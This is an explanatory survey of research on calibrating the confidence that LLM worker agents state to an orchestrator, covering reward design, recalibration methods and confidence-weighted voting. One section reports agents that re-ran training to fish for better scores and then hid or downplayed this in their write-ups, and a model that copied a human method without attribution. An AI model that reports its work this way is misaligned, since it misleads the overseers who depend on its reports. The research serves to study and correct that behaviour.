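Models' estimates may be poor because their token probabilities contain better information that gets lost when they put their confidence into words. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. It compared the confidence each model stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect match.

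A low correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities doesn't show which is wrong, since both can be miscalibrated. It matters more in practice that many models use only a few values near the top of the scale, which makes their stated confidence about as little help as worker A's constant 90% in the earlier example.

Models trained further to follow instructions were worse calibrated than their base models, with an average calibration error of 0.29 compared with 0.19. Workers have to follow instructions, so an orchestrator will nearly always use this kind of model.

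Zhang and colleagues also found that putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its link to the token probabilities. Telling the model to report its internal probabilities made no significant difference. Example scores in the prompt mattered more. When the examples all had the same score, the model's own scores bunched together, and examples with slightly different scores worked better. An orchestrator should therefore ask every worker in the same words if it will compare their answers.

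### Overstatement in newer models' reports

The most recent models still overstate their results in writing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's produced no real improvement.

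Both models' write-ups suggested otherwise. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed.

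GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, scored highest. It based its method on a partial copy of the human one, without attribution.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. One recurring fault was the agents' poor judgment about what is good enough to publish.

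These are written claims rather than stated probabilities, so they can't be scored for calibration. They do show that a report can mislead without containing a false sentence. An orchestrator that received only Sol's summary could not have known about the repeated runs.

### Why ordinary rewards lead to inflated confidence

Much of the training behind reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, a program checks the answer, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same reward as a mistake. Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and the reward doesn't penalize overconfidence.

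Agents' stated confidence becomes less reliable if they are rewarded for expressing high confidence. Suppose an orchestrator accepts every report with a stated confidence of at least 80% and rewards workers for each accepted report. A worker's best strategy is then to state at least 80% every time, whatever its true chance of success.

Some rewards that look fair also encourage workers to overstate their confidence. Suppose a worker states confidence *c* and earns *c* if it is right and 1 − *c* if it is wrong. A worker with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it reports 60%, but 0.60 if it claims 100%.

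A reward of 1 minus the Brier score doesn't have this flaw. If the true chance of being right is *p*, then

expected reward = 1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*²

= 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on *c*. It is zero when *c* equals *p* and lowers the reward for any other report, so the worker does best by reporting honestly. The worker with a 60% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.76 if it says 60%, 0.67 if it says 90% and 0.60 if it says 100%. Scores with this property are called *proper scoring rules*.

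With a Brier reward alone, a worker can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore add the ordinary reward for being right. A worker that honestly states its chance *p* of being right then expects a reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the worker does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true chance of being right.

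This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, for example, adds the logarithm of the probability the worker assigned to the actual outcome. Under that rule, an honest worker with a 50% chance of being right expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a worker who deliberately answers wrong and reports 0% confidence gets 0.

The proof shows that such a reward gives a model the right incentive, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee the trained model will be calibrated. An honest worker may also be unable to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. The best it can then do is report its average success rate every time, like worker B in the earlier example.

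### What better rewards have achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not always know the answer. The table compares the ordinary reward with the combined one, both on the same kind of question and on average over six other question sets.

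| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, same kind of question | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward, same kind of question | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary reward, other questions | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward, other questions | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the ordinary reward produced the same scores as a worker that always claims 100% confidence would get, with a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error and made the confidence figures moderately useful for ranking answers, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, the figures remained moderately useful for ranking, but the calibration error was still 0.21, so an orchestrator could not safely take such a worker's figures literally on a new kind of subtask.

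The combined reward does not always improve ranking. In a later paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's confidence also responded too little to difficulty. Between an easier and a harder test, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

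Even before this training, the three models studied gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. This limits the training, because reinforcement learning can only reward or penalize reports that the model produces, and the push towards a particular value is proportional to how often the model gives it. If a model gives 95% in 99 of 100 attempts when the right figure is 40%, training has little chance to reward a report near 40%. It mostly shifts the model among a few high values it already uses, which can correct its average confidence without separating good answers from bad.

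To address this, Wang and colleagues first train the model on examples with a wide range of confidence figures. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The model learns from the confidence figures of all the answers, but only from the reasoning of the right ones. Across 16 benchmarks, this extra stage improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

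*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the ranking more directly. It adds rewards for coverage at chosen levels of risk (roughly, how many answers a user could accept while keeping errors below a limit) and for using varied confidence figures. With these rewards, removing the Brier term made little difference or even helped.

Agents usually have to judge whether a whole attempt will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at each step of a simulated household task, its chance of eventually completing it. The training used Brier-type rewards, which compared each stated probability with the final outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

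Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that failure is common. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts have more steps, and training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent also got better at ranking steps in successful attempts above steps in failed ones, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56 to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training.

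Hathidara then separated two abilities that these figures combine: knowing which tasks are too hard, and knowing which attempts at the same task will fail. In the household tasks, training improved only the first. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, the trained agent was no better than the untrained one at assigning higher confidence to the successful attempt. In a second environment, a text-based game, the trained agent was better at this over the first few steps, but not over the full attempt.

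A worker that can identify hard tasks can help an orchestrator decide which reports to check. When two workers give conflicting answers to the same subtask, however, the difficulty is the same for both, and the orchestrator has to determine which attempt went wrong. Training has so far improved workers' ability to identify failed attempts less than their ability to identify hard tasks, at least in the small models that these researchers used.

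## Correcting stated confidence against observed outcomes

An orchestrator can seldom retrain its workers, but it can correct their stated confidence if it finds out which of their past outputs were right. The usual methods compare a worker's past stated confidence with how often it was right, then adjust the confidence it states next accordingly.

Each worker needs its own correction, because the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models. Suppose worker D reports 90% on ten subtasks and gets six right, while worker E reports 70% on ten similar subtasks and gets eight right. An orchestrator that takes these figures literally sides with D whenever the two disagree, although E is the better choice. A shared correction doesn't help. Cutting every figure by a third correctly lowers D's to 60%, but it also lowers E's to 47%, when it should rise to 80%.

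### Three corrections and the data they need

*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve to a worker's past results. It converts the stated confidence *c* to log-odds, multiplies by a slope *a* and adds a constant *b*:

corrected log-odds = *a* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)) + *b*

Platt scaling converts an agent's stated confidence to log-odds, multiplies by *a*, adds *b*, and converts the result back to a probability. The orchestrator chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed outcomes most probable. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.7, a stated 95% becomes 68%, 90% becomes 60% and 70% becomes 43%. The method requires past outputs with known outcomes, including both successes and failures, but the set can be fairly small because there are only two numbers to estimate. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the orchestrator has to cap it, for example at 99%.

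*Histogram binning* sorts past outputs into bins by stated confidence, then replaces each new output's stated confidence with the share of past outputs in its bin that were right. This can fit any relationship between stated confidence and accuracy, but every bin needs enough outcomes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) sets a minimum of ten per bin, which is very few. If a bin's true accuracy is 60%, the share observed in ten outputs will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, compared with about five points in 100 outputs. *Isotonic regression* is a more constrained version that merges neighboring groups whenever a higher stated confidence would otherwise get a lower corrected one.

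*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares these methods on the stated confidence of small open models, fitting them on half of each model's answers and testing them on the other half. The comparison includes *temperature scaling*, which is Platt scaling without the constant. The table shows expected calibration errors.

| Model and question set | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
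|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Platt scaling was the best method in three rows and nearly the best in the fourth. Histogram binning did worse than no correction in the last row. Temperature scaling left large errors in the first three rows, probably because it can't move a stated confidence from above 50% to below it. If a worker says 90% and is right 25% of the time, temperature scaling can only lower the 90% to just above 50%.

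*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that histogram binning and isotonic regression tend to overfit on software engineering benchmarks, which are usually too small for these methods. An orchestrator with a few dozen outcomes per worker faces the same problem.

A *moving average* of accuracy requires no prepared set of past outputs, only a steady supply of new outcomes. After each one, the orchestrator updates the average:

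new average = 0.96 × old average + 0.04 × outcome

The moving average counts each success as 1 and each failure as 0. Each result's weight falls by 4% with every new result, so the average mostly reflects the last few dozen. For a worker that is right 60% of the time, the average is typically off by about seven percentage points, which makes it as precise as a plain average of 49 outcomes. On its own, a moving average ignores the confidence the worker stated for the current item.

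### Fixing the level without improving the ranking

A correction that keeps a worker's confidence figures in the same order can't change their AUROC. Platt scaling keeps the order whenever its slope is positive, as it was for all 22 model-task pairs in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Isotonic regression can't reverse the order either, though it can create ties.

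Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, measured this on 23,391 answers to olympiad mathematics problems from copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The model's average stated confidence was 79%, but only 52% of its answers were right. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008 on problems not used to fit it. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.721 to 0.720.

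The correction still changes which answers an orchestrator would accept. With a threshold of at least 70% stated confidence, it would have accepted 75% of the answers, of which 59% were right. After correction, the same threshold accepts 14% of the answers, of which 91% are right. A stricter threshold on the original figures could have selected much the same answers, but the orchestrator would have had no basis for choosing that threshold.

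A correction can produce excellent calibration while leaving the confidence figures useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues with Google's Gemma 4 31B, wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.44. Isotonic regression can't reverse such a ranking, only merge the figures into something close to the model's average accuracy, which was 49%. The calibration error fell from 0.443 to 0.001, but the AUROC rose only to 0.53. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) similarly reports that Platt scaling often reduced the error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 but left the corrected confidence uninformative.

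Correcting each worker's figures separately can nevertheless improve the ranking *between* workers. In a single list of D's and E's twenty outputs, the original figures rank all of D's outputs above all of E's, and the AUROC is 0.38, worse than chance. The separate corrections put E's outputs first and raise the AUROC to 0.62. Within each worker's outputs, the AUROC stays at 0.5.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) found a related effect in 66 of 239 comparisons between scoring methods. In all 239, one method ranked examples better than the other on every task, but in those 66 it ranked them worse when the tasks were pooled. Aligning the scores separately for each task removed all 66 reversals without changing any ranking within a task.

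To rank one worker's outputs better, the orchestrator has to let the correction reverse their order or use more information. Histogram binning can rank a worker's 85% outputs above its 95% outputs if the 85% outputs have done better. But with little data, such a reversal is often due to noise, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites evidence that histogram binning consistently makes rankings worse.

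Jiang and colleagues tried adding information, such as the number of discussion rounds. This raised the AUROC over all answers from 0.721 to 0.806, but it didn't help to choose between answers to the same problem. The round number was the most useful addition, and it was the same for all the answers being compared.

### MARGIN step by step

*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) combines bins with moving averages, so it can keep correcting each worker's stated confidence while the system is in use. It needs only each worker's answers, stated confidence and eventual outcomes.

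It first divides stated confidence into three bands, with boundaries at one third and two thirds. For each worker and band, it keeps a moving average of accuracy and another of stated confidence, both with the update rate of 0.04 used above. Both averages start at the middle of the band.

The correction factor is the worker's observed accuracy divided by its average stated confidence. If a worker has been right 60% of the time at an average stated confidence of 0.90, the factor is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. Multiplying the worker's new stated confidences by this factor reduces 0.90 to about 0.60 and 0.75 to about 0.50.

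A band with few outcomes gives an unreliable ratio, so MARGIN blends it with the worker's ratio over all bands. After *n* outcomes in a band, the band's own ratio gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 100). Suppose the worker's overall ratio is 0.80. With 25 outcomes in the top band, the blended factor is 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.77, and a stated 0.90 becomes 0.70. With 300 outcomes, the same stated 0.90 becomes 0.63. The corrected confidence is therefore close to the example's 0.60 only after many outcomes, or when the overall ratio is also close to 0.67.

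Finally, MARGIN adds up the corrected confidences for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Once the outcomes are known, it updates each worker's averages in the band the worker used. The vote adds corrected probabilities rather than their log-odds, so it has the same flaw as weighting by raw accuracy.

Bands let MARGIN treat a worker's high and low confidence figures differently, but models rarely state low confidence. If nearly all of a worker's figures fall in the top band, MARGIN multiplies them by about the same factor and keeps their order. It can then help mainly in comparing workers.

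### Why failures should not count for more

It may seem prudent to lower a worker's average quickly after a failure and raise it slowly after a success. Armstrong proves that this biases the estimate. Suppose a worker is right 80% of the time and the update rate is 0.02 after a success and 0.06 after a failure. The average settles around the value *m* at which the expected rises and falls cancel out:

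0.8 × 0.02 × (1 − *m*) = 0.2 × 0.06 × *m*

This gives *m* = 0.57 instead of 0.80. Unequal rates multiply the worker's odds by the ratio of the two rates. Here that ratio is one third, so odds of 4 to 1 become 1.33 to 1. With the same ratio, a worker that is right 60% of the time gets an estimate of 33%, which would make its weight negative in a log-odds vote on a yes-or-no question.

Reputation systems often lower a participant's score faster after failures than they raise it after successes, to deter participants from building a good name and then cheating. Armstrong assumes that language models don't adjust their confidence strategically in response to the correction. That assumption is less safe for a worker whose training rewarded it for getting reports accepted. But if the only reason for a faster penalty is that errors are harmful, the orchestrator can instead keep the estimate unbiased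 and raise its threshold for accepting a report.

### Results on coding problems

Armstrong tested the method on 18 models. On BigCodeBench, a set of hard coding problems, the more confident models tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.69). When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident one was right only 42.4% of the time. After correction, this rose to 63.4%, and the share of problems on which the vote selected a working program rose from 13.9% to 27.9%.

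Unusually, the voting counted only identical code as agreement. Two programs that did the same thing but differed in a variable name were separate answers, so workers seldom voted for the same one. Many models also give the same few confidence values, so most votes weighted by uncorrected confidence ended in a tie. The 13.9% figure comes from always taking the first tied answer in a fixed order of models. The table instead treats each tie as a random choice among the tied answers.

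| Benchmark | Ties, uncorrected | Ties, corrected | Correct selections, uncorrected | Correct selections, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 62.2% | 16.1% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| MBPP | 59.9% | 3.2% | 81.6% | 92.2% |
| BigCodeBench | 78.5% | 1.2% | 15.1% | 27.9% |

The gains remain, so they don't come from an unlucky order of models. On BigCodeBench the gain is 12.8 points, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 17.4.

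These results compare corrected confidence only with uncorrected confidence. The revised paper and its appendices give no result for an unweighted vote or for the best single model. An unweighted vote would probably have done badly, because when few programs are identical, it is close to choosing among the workers' answers at random.

The best single model is a stronger baseline. When every worker gives a different answer, the vote picks the one from the worker with the highest corrected confidence. If the workers all state similar confidence, that is usually the worker with the best recent accuracy. An orchestrator might have done as well by finding the strongest model and calling only that one, at a fraction of the cost.

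### When the workload changes

A correction learned on one kind of work can be wrong for another. A worker that says 95% and is right on 90% of simple functions may still say 95% on hard problems where it is right 30% of the time. A correction fitted once on the simple functions will turn 95% into 90% on the hard problems too.

Armstrong measured this by moving models from easier coding problems to BigCodeBench, where their uncorrected confidence had a calibration error of 66.8 percentage points. MARGIN reduced the error to about 13 points. In an earlier version of the paper, Platt scaling fitted only on the easier problems left an error of 53 to 57 points.

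A moving average takes time to reflect a change in a worker's accuracy. With an update rate of 0.04, if accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.30, the average is still about 0.52 after 25 outcomes and 0.33 after 75. During that time, the orchestrator trusts the worker too much. A higher update rate shortens the delay but makes the average noisier. Raising the rate to 0.2 increases the typical random error from 7 percentage points to 16 for a worker that is right 60% of the time.

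When all the methods started on BigCodeBench without prior history, four of five simpler methods had a lower calibration error than MARGIN, by 3 to 8 points. The fifth had a higher error, but the difference could be due to chance. One of the four ignores the worker's stated confidence and uses the share of its recent outputs that were right. Its error was 7.4 points lower than MARGIN's.

So on this benchmark, most of the improvement in calibration required only an up-to-date estimate of how often each model succeeds. Part of MARGIN's disadvantage may come from its accuracy average for the top band, which starts at 0.83, far above what most models achieve on such hard problems. After 25 outcomes, 36% of that initial error remains. The simpler methods that use only a window of recent outcomes discard the starting value after the first outcome.

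### Outcomes from chosen workers only

In the setups described so far, the orchestrator learns whether every worker was right. In practice, it often picks one answer, tests it and discards the rest. When Armstrong gave MARGIN only the chosen worker's outcome, the calibration error rose by about 30 points.

One reason is that there are fewer outcomes. BigCodeBench has 148 problems here, so 18 workers chosen equally often would get about eight outcomes each. After eight updates at a rate of 0.04, the starting value still has 72% of the weight in a moving average.

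The orchestrator's choices also tend to correct overestimates of a worker's accuracy, but can leave underestimates in place indefinitely. Suppose worker F is right 70% of the time, but an unlucky run lowers the orchestrator's estimate to 45%, while worker G is right 55% of the time and is estimated accurately. The orchestrator now prefers G, so it sees no more outcomes from F and its estimate of F stays at 45%. If it had overrated F instead, it would have chosen F often and soon discovered the error.

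The orchestrator could break this pattern by checking every worker's output on a random tenth of subtasks, whichever answer it used. It would then keep collecting outcomes for F, and F's estimate would recover. The checks have to be random because answers that win a vote are more likely to be right than the same worker's other answers. If the orchestrator also checks every chosen answer, it can weight each outcome by the inverse of its chance of being checked. An unchosen answer with a one-in-ten chance of being checked would then count ten times as much as a chosen one.

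Checking fewer outcomes makes the corrections slower to adapt when the workload changes. If one subtask in ten is checked, a moving average that mostly reflects the last 25 checked outcomes covers about 250 subtasks.

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how to use a limited number of checks when choosing between models. It measures *regret*, the total quality lost compared with always choosing the best model for each prompt. If the orchestrator checks all the models on *m* prompts, the upper bound on regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*, so halving the bound takes four times as many checks. If it checks only the chosen model on *m* prompts, the bound is √*K* times larger, where *K* is the number of models, or about 4.2 times larger for 18 models.

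Checking all 18 models also takes 18 times as many individual checks per prompt, and for an equal total number of checks the two bounds are the same. But checking every model lets the orchestrator always use the one that currently looks best. If it checks only the models it chooses, it must sometimes choose one it has little data on, and accept a worse answer, to learn about that model. If the workers have already answered in parallel, the orchestrator can avoid this by checking their unused answers.

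Wei and colleagues also found that checking at regular intervals works nearly as well as an ideal schedule, provided the orchestrator can go back and check the past prompts it would learn the most from. If it only checks whichever prompt comes up, the checked prompts may differ from the rest, and it may learn little about most of its work.

If the orchestrator calls only one worker for each subtask, there are no unused answers to check. It can instead give a small share of subtasks to randomly chosen workers, which is one of the standard exploration rules listed in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025). *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) reduces the need for such experiments by using earlier performance data to estimate how some of the models the router didn't call would have done. These estimates are less reliable when the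 earlier work differs from the current subtasks.

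## Weighting parallel answers by confidence

When several attempts at the same question give different answers, the orchestrator can weight each answer by its confidence. It first groups equivalent answers, so that "12", "twelve" and "12 endpoints" count as one. It then adds up the confidences in each group and takes the answer with the largest total. The attempts can come from different models or from repeated runs of one model.

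### Five attempts at one question

Suppose an orchestrator asks five workers how many endpoints in a codebase lack a permission check.

| Attempt | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50% |
| 2 | 14 | 40% |
| 3 | 14 | 45% |
| 4 | 12 | 90% |
| 5 | 12 | 80% |

A majority vote picks 14, by three votes to two. The weighted vote picks 12, by 1.70 to 1.35.

If all five workers had reported 90%, the totals would be 2.7 for 14 and 1.8 for 12, and the majority would win. It would also win if they had all reported 30%. Only differences in confidence between attempts at the same question can therefore change the winner.

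Those differences have to be large to change the result. Two agents can outvote three only if their average confidence is more than 1.5 times that of the three. This can't happen if all the confidences lie between 70% and 100%, as they often do with overconfident agents, because two votes then add up to at most 2.0 and three to at least 2.1.

The orchestrator can transform the confidences before adding them, so that differences between them count for more. Suppose three workers answer 14, each with 85% confidence, and two answer 12, each with 95% confidence. Adding the raw confidences favors 14, by 2.55 to 1.90. Adding the log-odds weights from earlier favors 12, by 5.89 to 5.20, but those weights assume calibrated confidences, independent errors and only two possible answers.

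Another way to stretch them is a *softmax*, which replaces each confidence *c* with *e* to the power *c*/*T*. The orchestrator chooses the number *T*, called the temperature. At *T* = 0.1, a vote at 95% counts 2.7 times as much as one at 85%, so 12 wins. At *T* = 1, it counts only 1.1 times as much, and 14 wins. A very high temperature turns the weighted vote into a majority vote, and with one near zero, the most confident attempt's answer wins.

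### From counting answers to weighting them

The usual starting point is *self-consistency*, a 2022 method that samples several chains of reasoning from one model and takes the most frequent answer. In the original experiments, weighting the votes by the probability of each response didn't help. In ReConcile, a 2023 method, several different models discuss a question over a few rounds and then vote. Each vote is weighted by the model's stated confidence, which a fixed rule first scales down to offset overconfidence.

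In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted repeated answers from one model by confidence and found that the weighting helped. They tested their method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, on nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions.

The researchers compared four confidence scores. For the first, the model rated its finished response as either 0 or 1, and for the second, it used a scale from 0 to 100. The third, *P(True)*, is the probability that the model assigns to the token "1" when it has to choose between 0 and 1. The fourth is the average probability of the response's tokens. The researchers put each score through a softmax and tuned the temperature on a tenth of the questions.

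The table shows results for ten attempts per question. Accuracy gains are relative to a majority vote over the same number of attempts.

| Score | Attempts a majority vote needs to match ten weighted ones | Accuracy gain | Right answer scores above wrong one | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.2% | 52.2% | 0.005 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.4% | 56.1% | 0.046 |
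| Response probability | 14.6 | 0.8% | 59.0% | 0.090 |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 1.1% | 62.3% | 0.030 |

With P(True), ten weighted attempts were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, a saving of 46%. With five weighted attempts, the saving was 41%. Accuracy rose by only about 1%, but a majority vote improves so slowly as attempts are added that matching even this small gain without weighting takes many more attempts. Response probability needs no extra tokens, and each of the other three scores needs about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token, while a response usually has hundreds. An orchestrator without access to token probabilities has to use stated confidence, which saved at most 30% of attempts.

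Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) only for that, they still gained 0.7% with ten attempts, and 1.3% of a possible 1.6% with five. With ten attempts, always taking the highest-scoring answer gave accuracy 4.5% below a majority vote. More attempts make it more likely that one is confidently wrong.

A badly chosen temperature can also make weighting harmful. With stated confidence from 0 to 100 and a temperature of 1, accuracy fell 1.4% below the majority vote at ten attempts and 2.6% below it at thirty. On that scale, a difference of ten points multiplies a vote's weight by about 22,000, so the most confident attempt nearly always determines the answer. An orchestrator with no data for tuning should add the stated confidences, which still gained 0.4% over the majority vote at ten attempts.

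### Ranking attempts at the same question

The stated 0 or 1 is the least useful score in the table but also the best calibrated. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with an imaginary model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. It reports 95% confidence on every easy question and 5% on every hard one, so it is perfectly calibrated. If half the questions are easy, it also has an excellent AUROC of 0.95. But all its attempts at a given question have the same confidence, so a weighted vote always gives the same result as a majority vote.

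They therefore propose *within-question discrimination*, which works like AUROC, with 50% as chance, but compares only answers to the same question. Unlike calibration error, it ranks the four scores in the order of how much they improve the vote. Hathidara's household agents showed a similar gap. Training taught them which tasks were hard but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

The best score reached only 62%, but it reflected the quality of the reasoning. Two reviewers who didn't know the scores read 90 responses and found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of those with low confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. Low-confidence responses more often arrived at a result that was not among the options (38% against 13%) or left a calculation unfinished (22% against 2%).

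Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, tested whether training can improve the ranking. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in several ways and compared votes over parallel attempts for three of the resulting versions. The first was rewarded only for right answers. The second was trained with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, which also scores stated confidence. The third was trained with their own method, which uses a *probe*, a small network that estimates confidence from the model's internal state. This method rewarded the model when the probe's confidence was higher at points in the reasoning that led to right answers than at points that led to wrong ones.

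| Training | Single attempt | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Change from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-based reward | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% | +1.5 |
| Ordinary reward | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% | +0.4 |
| Combined reward | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% | −0.8 |

The first two rows use a probe's confidence, and the last uses stated confidence. Most of the stated figures were close to zero, with a median of 1%, but a smaller group was around 50%. One attempt at 50% outweighs 49 attempts at 1%, which may be why weighting made the results worse. In the other two versions, single attempts were about equally accurate, so the larger gain with the probe-based reward probably comes from better confidence estimates. An orchestrator can use a probe only if it has access to the model's internal state.

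Wang and colleagues point out that a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to rank its own attempts. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the version that weighting made less accurate was also the worst calibrated of the three. Taubenfeld and colleagues support this more directly with their comparison of four scores.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain in a small test with gpt-4.1-nano, an OpenAI model. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in eight classification tasks. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. When the model described its confidence in one of three phrases, and votes were weighted 3, 2 or 1 accordingly, the result was right 75.3% of the time. With confidence scores from 0 to 10, it was right 78.3% of the time. However, the prompt for the majority vote didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain may come from the change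 of prompt. An unweighted vote over the outputs that included scores would have shown how much. The researchers present the test only as an illustration.

### Search agents and copied text

Many worker agents base their answers on documents they retrieve. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) shows that token probabilities are a poor source of weights for these agents. The retrieved documents stay in the agent's context window, so when the agent repeats a name from one of them, the model assigns that name a high probability whether or not it answers the question. The paper calls this *copy inflation*.

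The most detailed analysis covered Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open search agent, on questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. Copied tokens had on average about 1.6 times the probability of other tokens. In the median attempt, 93% of the content tokens counted as copies, though the test was generous and included any word that appeared somewhere in the retrieved text.

Copying pushes the scores for a question towards the same high value. As the share of copied text rose, differences between attempts at the same question went from explaining 39% of the variation in scores to 20%. Questions that all eight attempts got wrong still had an average score of 87% of the maximum. A vote with such similar weights is almost the same as a majority vote.

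Leaving the copied tokens out of the score restored the differences between attempts in most of the ten settings tested, but it made the score worse at separating right attempts from wrong ones in nine of the ten. The copied tokens evidently contained most of the useful information as well as the distortion. When the researchers removed the documents and recalculated the probabilities of the same answers, the log-probability of copied tokens fell about twice as much as that of other tokens, which supports the claim that the documents cause the inflation.

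Kook and colleagues instead weight each attempt by how well its written answer matches its sources. The weight is the share of the answer's words, excluding very common ones, that appear in the best-matching document the agent retrieved. This needs no token probabilities or further model calls.

They compared the methods on four benchmarks, using five models and eight attempts per question. The table shows averages over the models. Its last column shows how often at least one attempt was right, which is the highest accuracy any vote could achieve.

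| Benchmark | Majority vote | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Document overlap | Any attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 70.4% | 71.4% | 72.1% | 73.8% | 80.6% |
| GAIA | 80.6% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| BrowseComp | 49.6% | 51.7% | 55.2% | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| FRAMES | 87.2% | 87.7% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Weighting by token probabilities beat the majority vote in 12 of the 20 pairs of benchmark and model, tied in six and lost in two. This count overstates the difference, because the two methods differed by a single question in eight of the wins and both losses. Weighting by document overlap beat the majority vote in all 20 pairs and never did worse than weighting by token probabilities.

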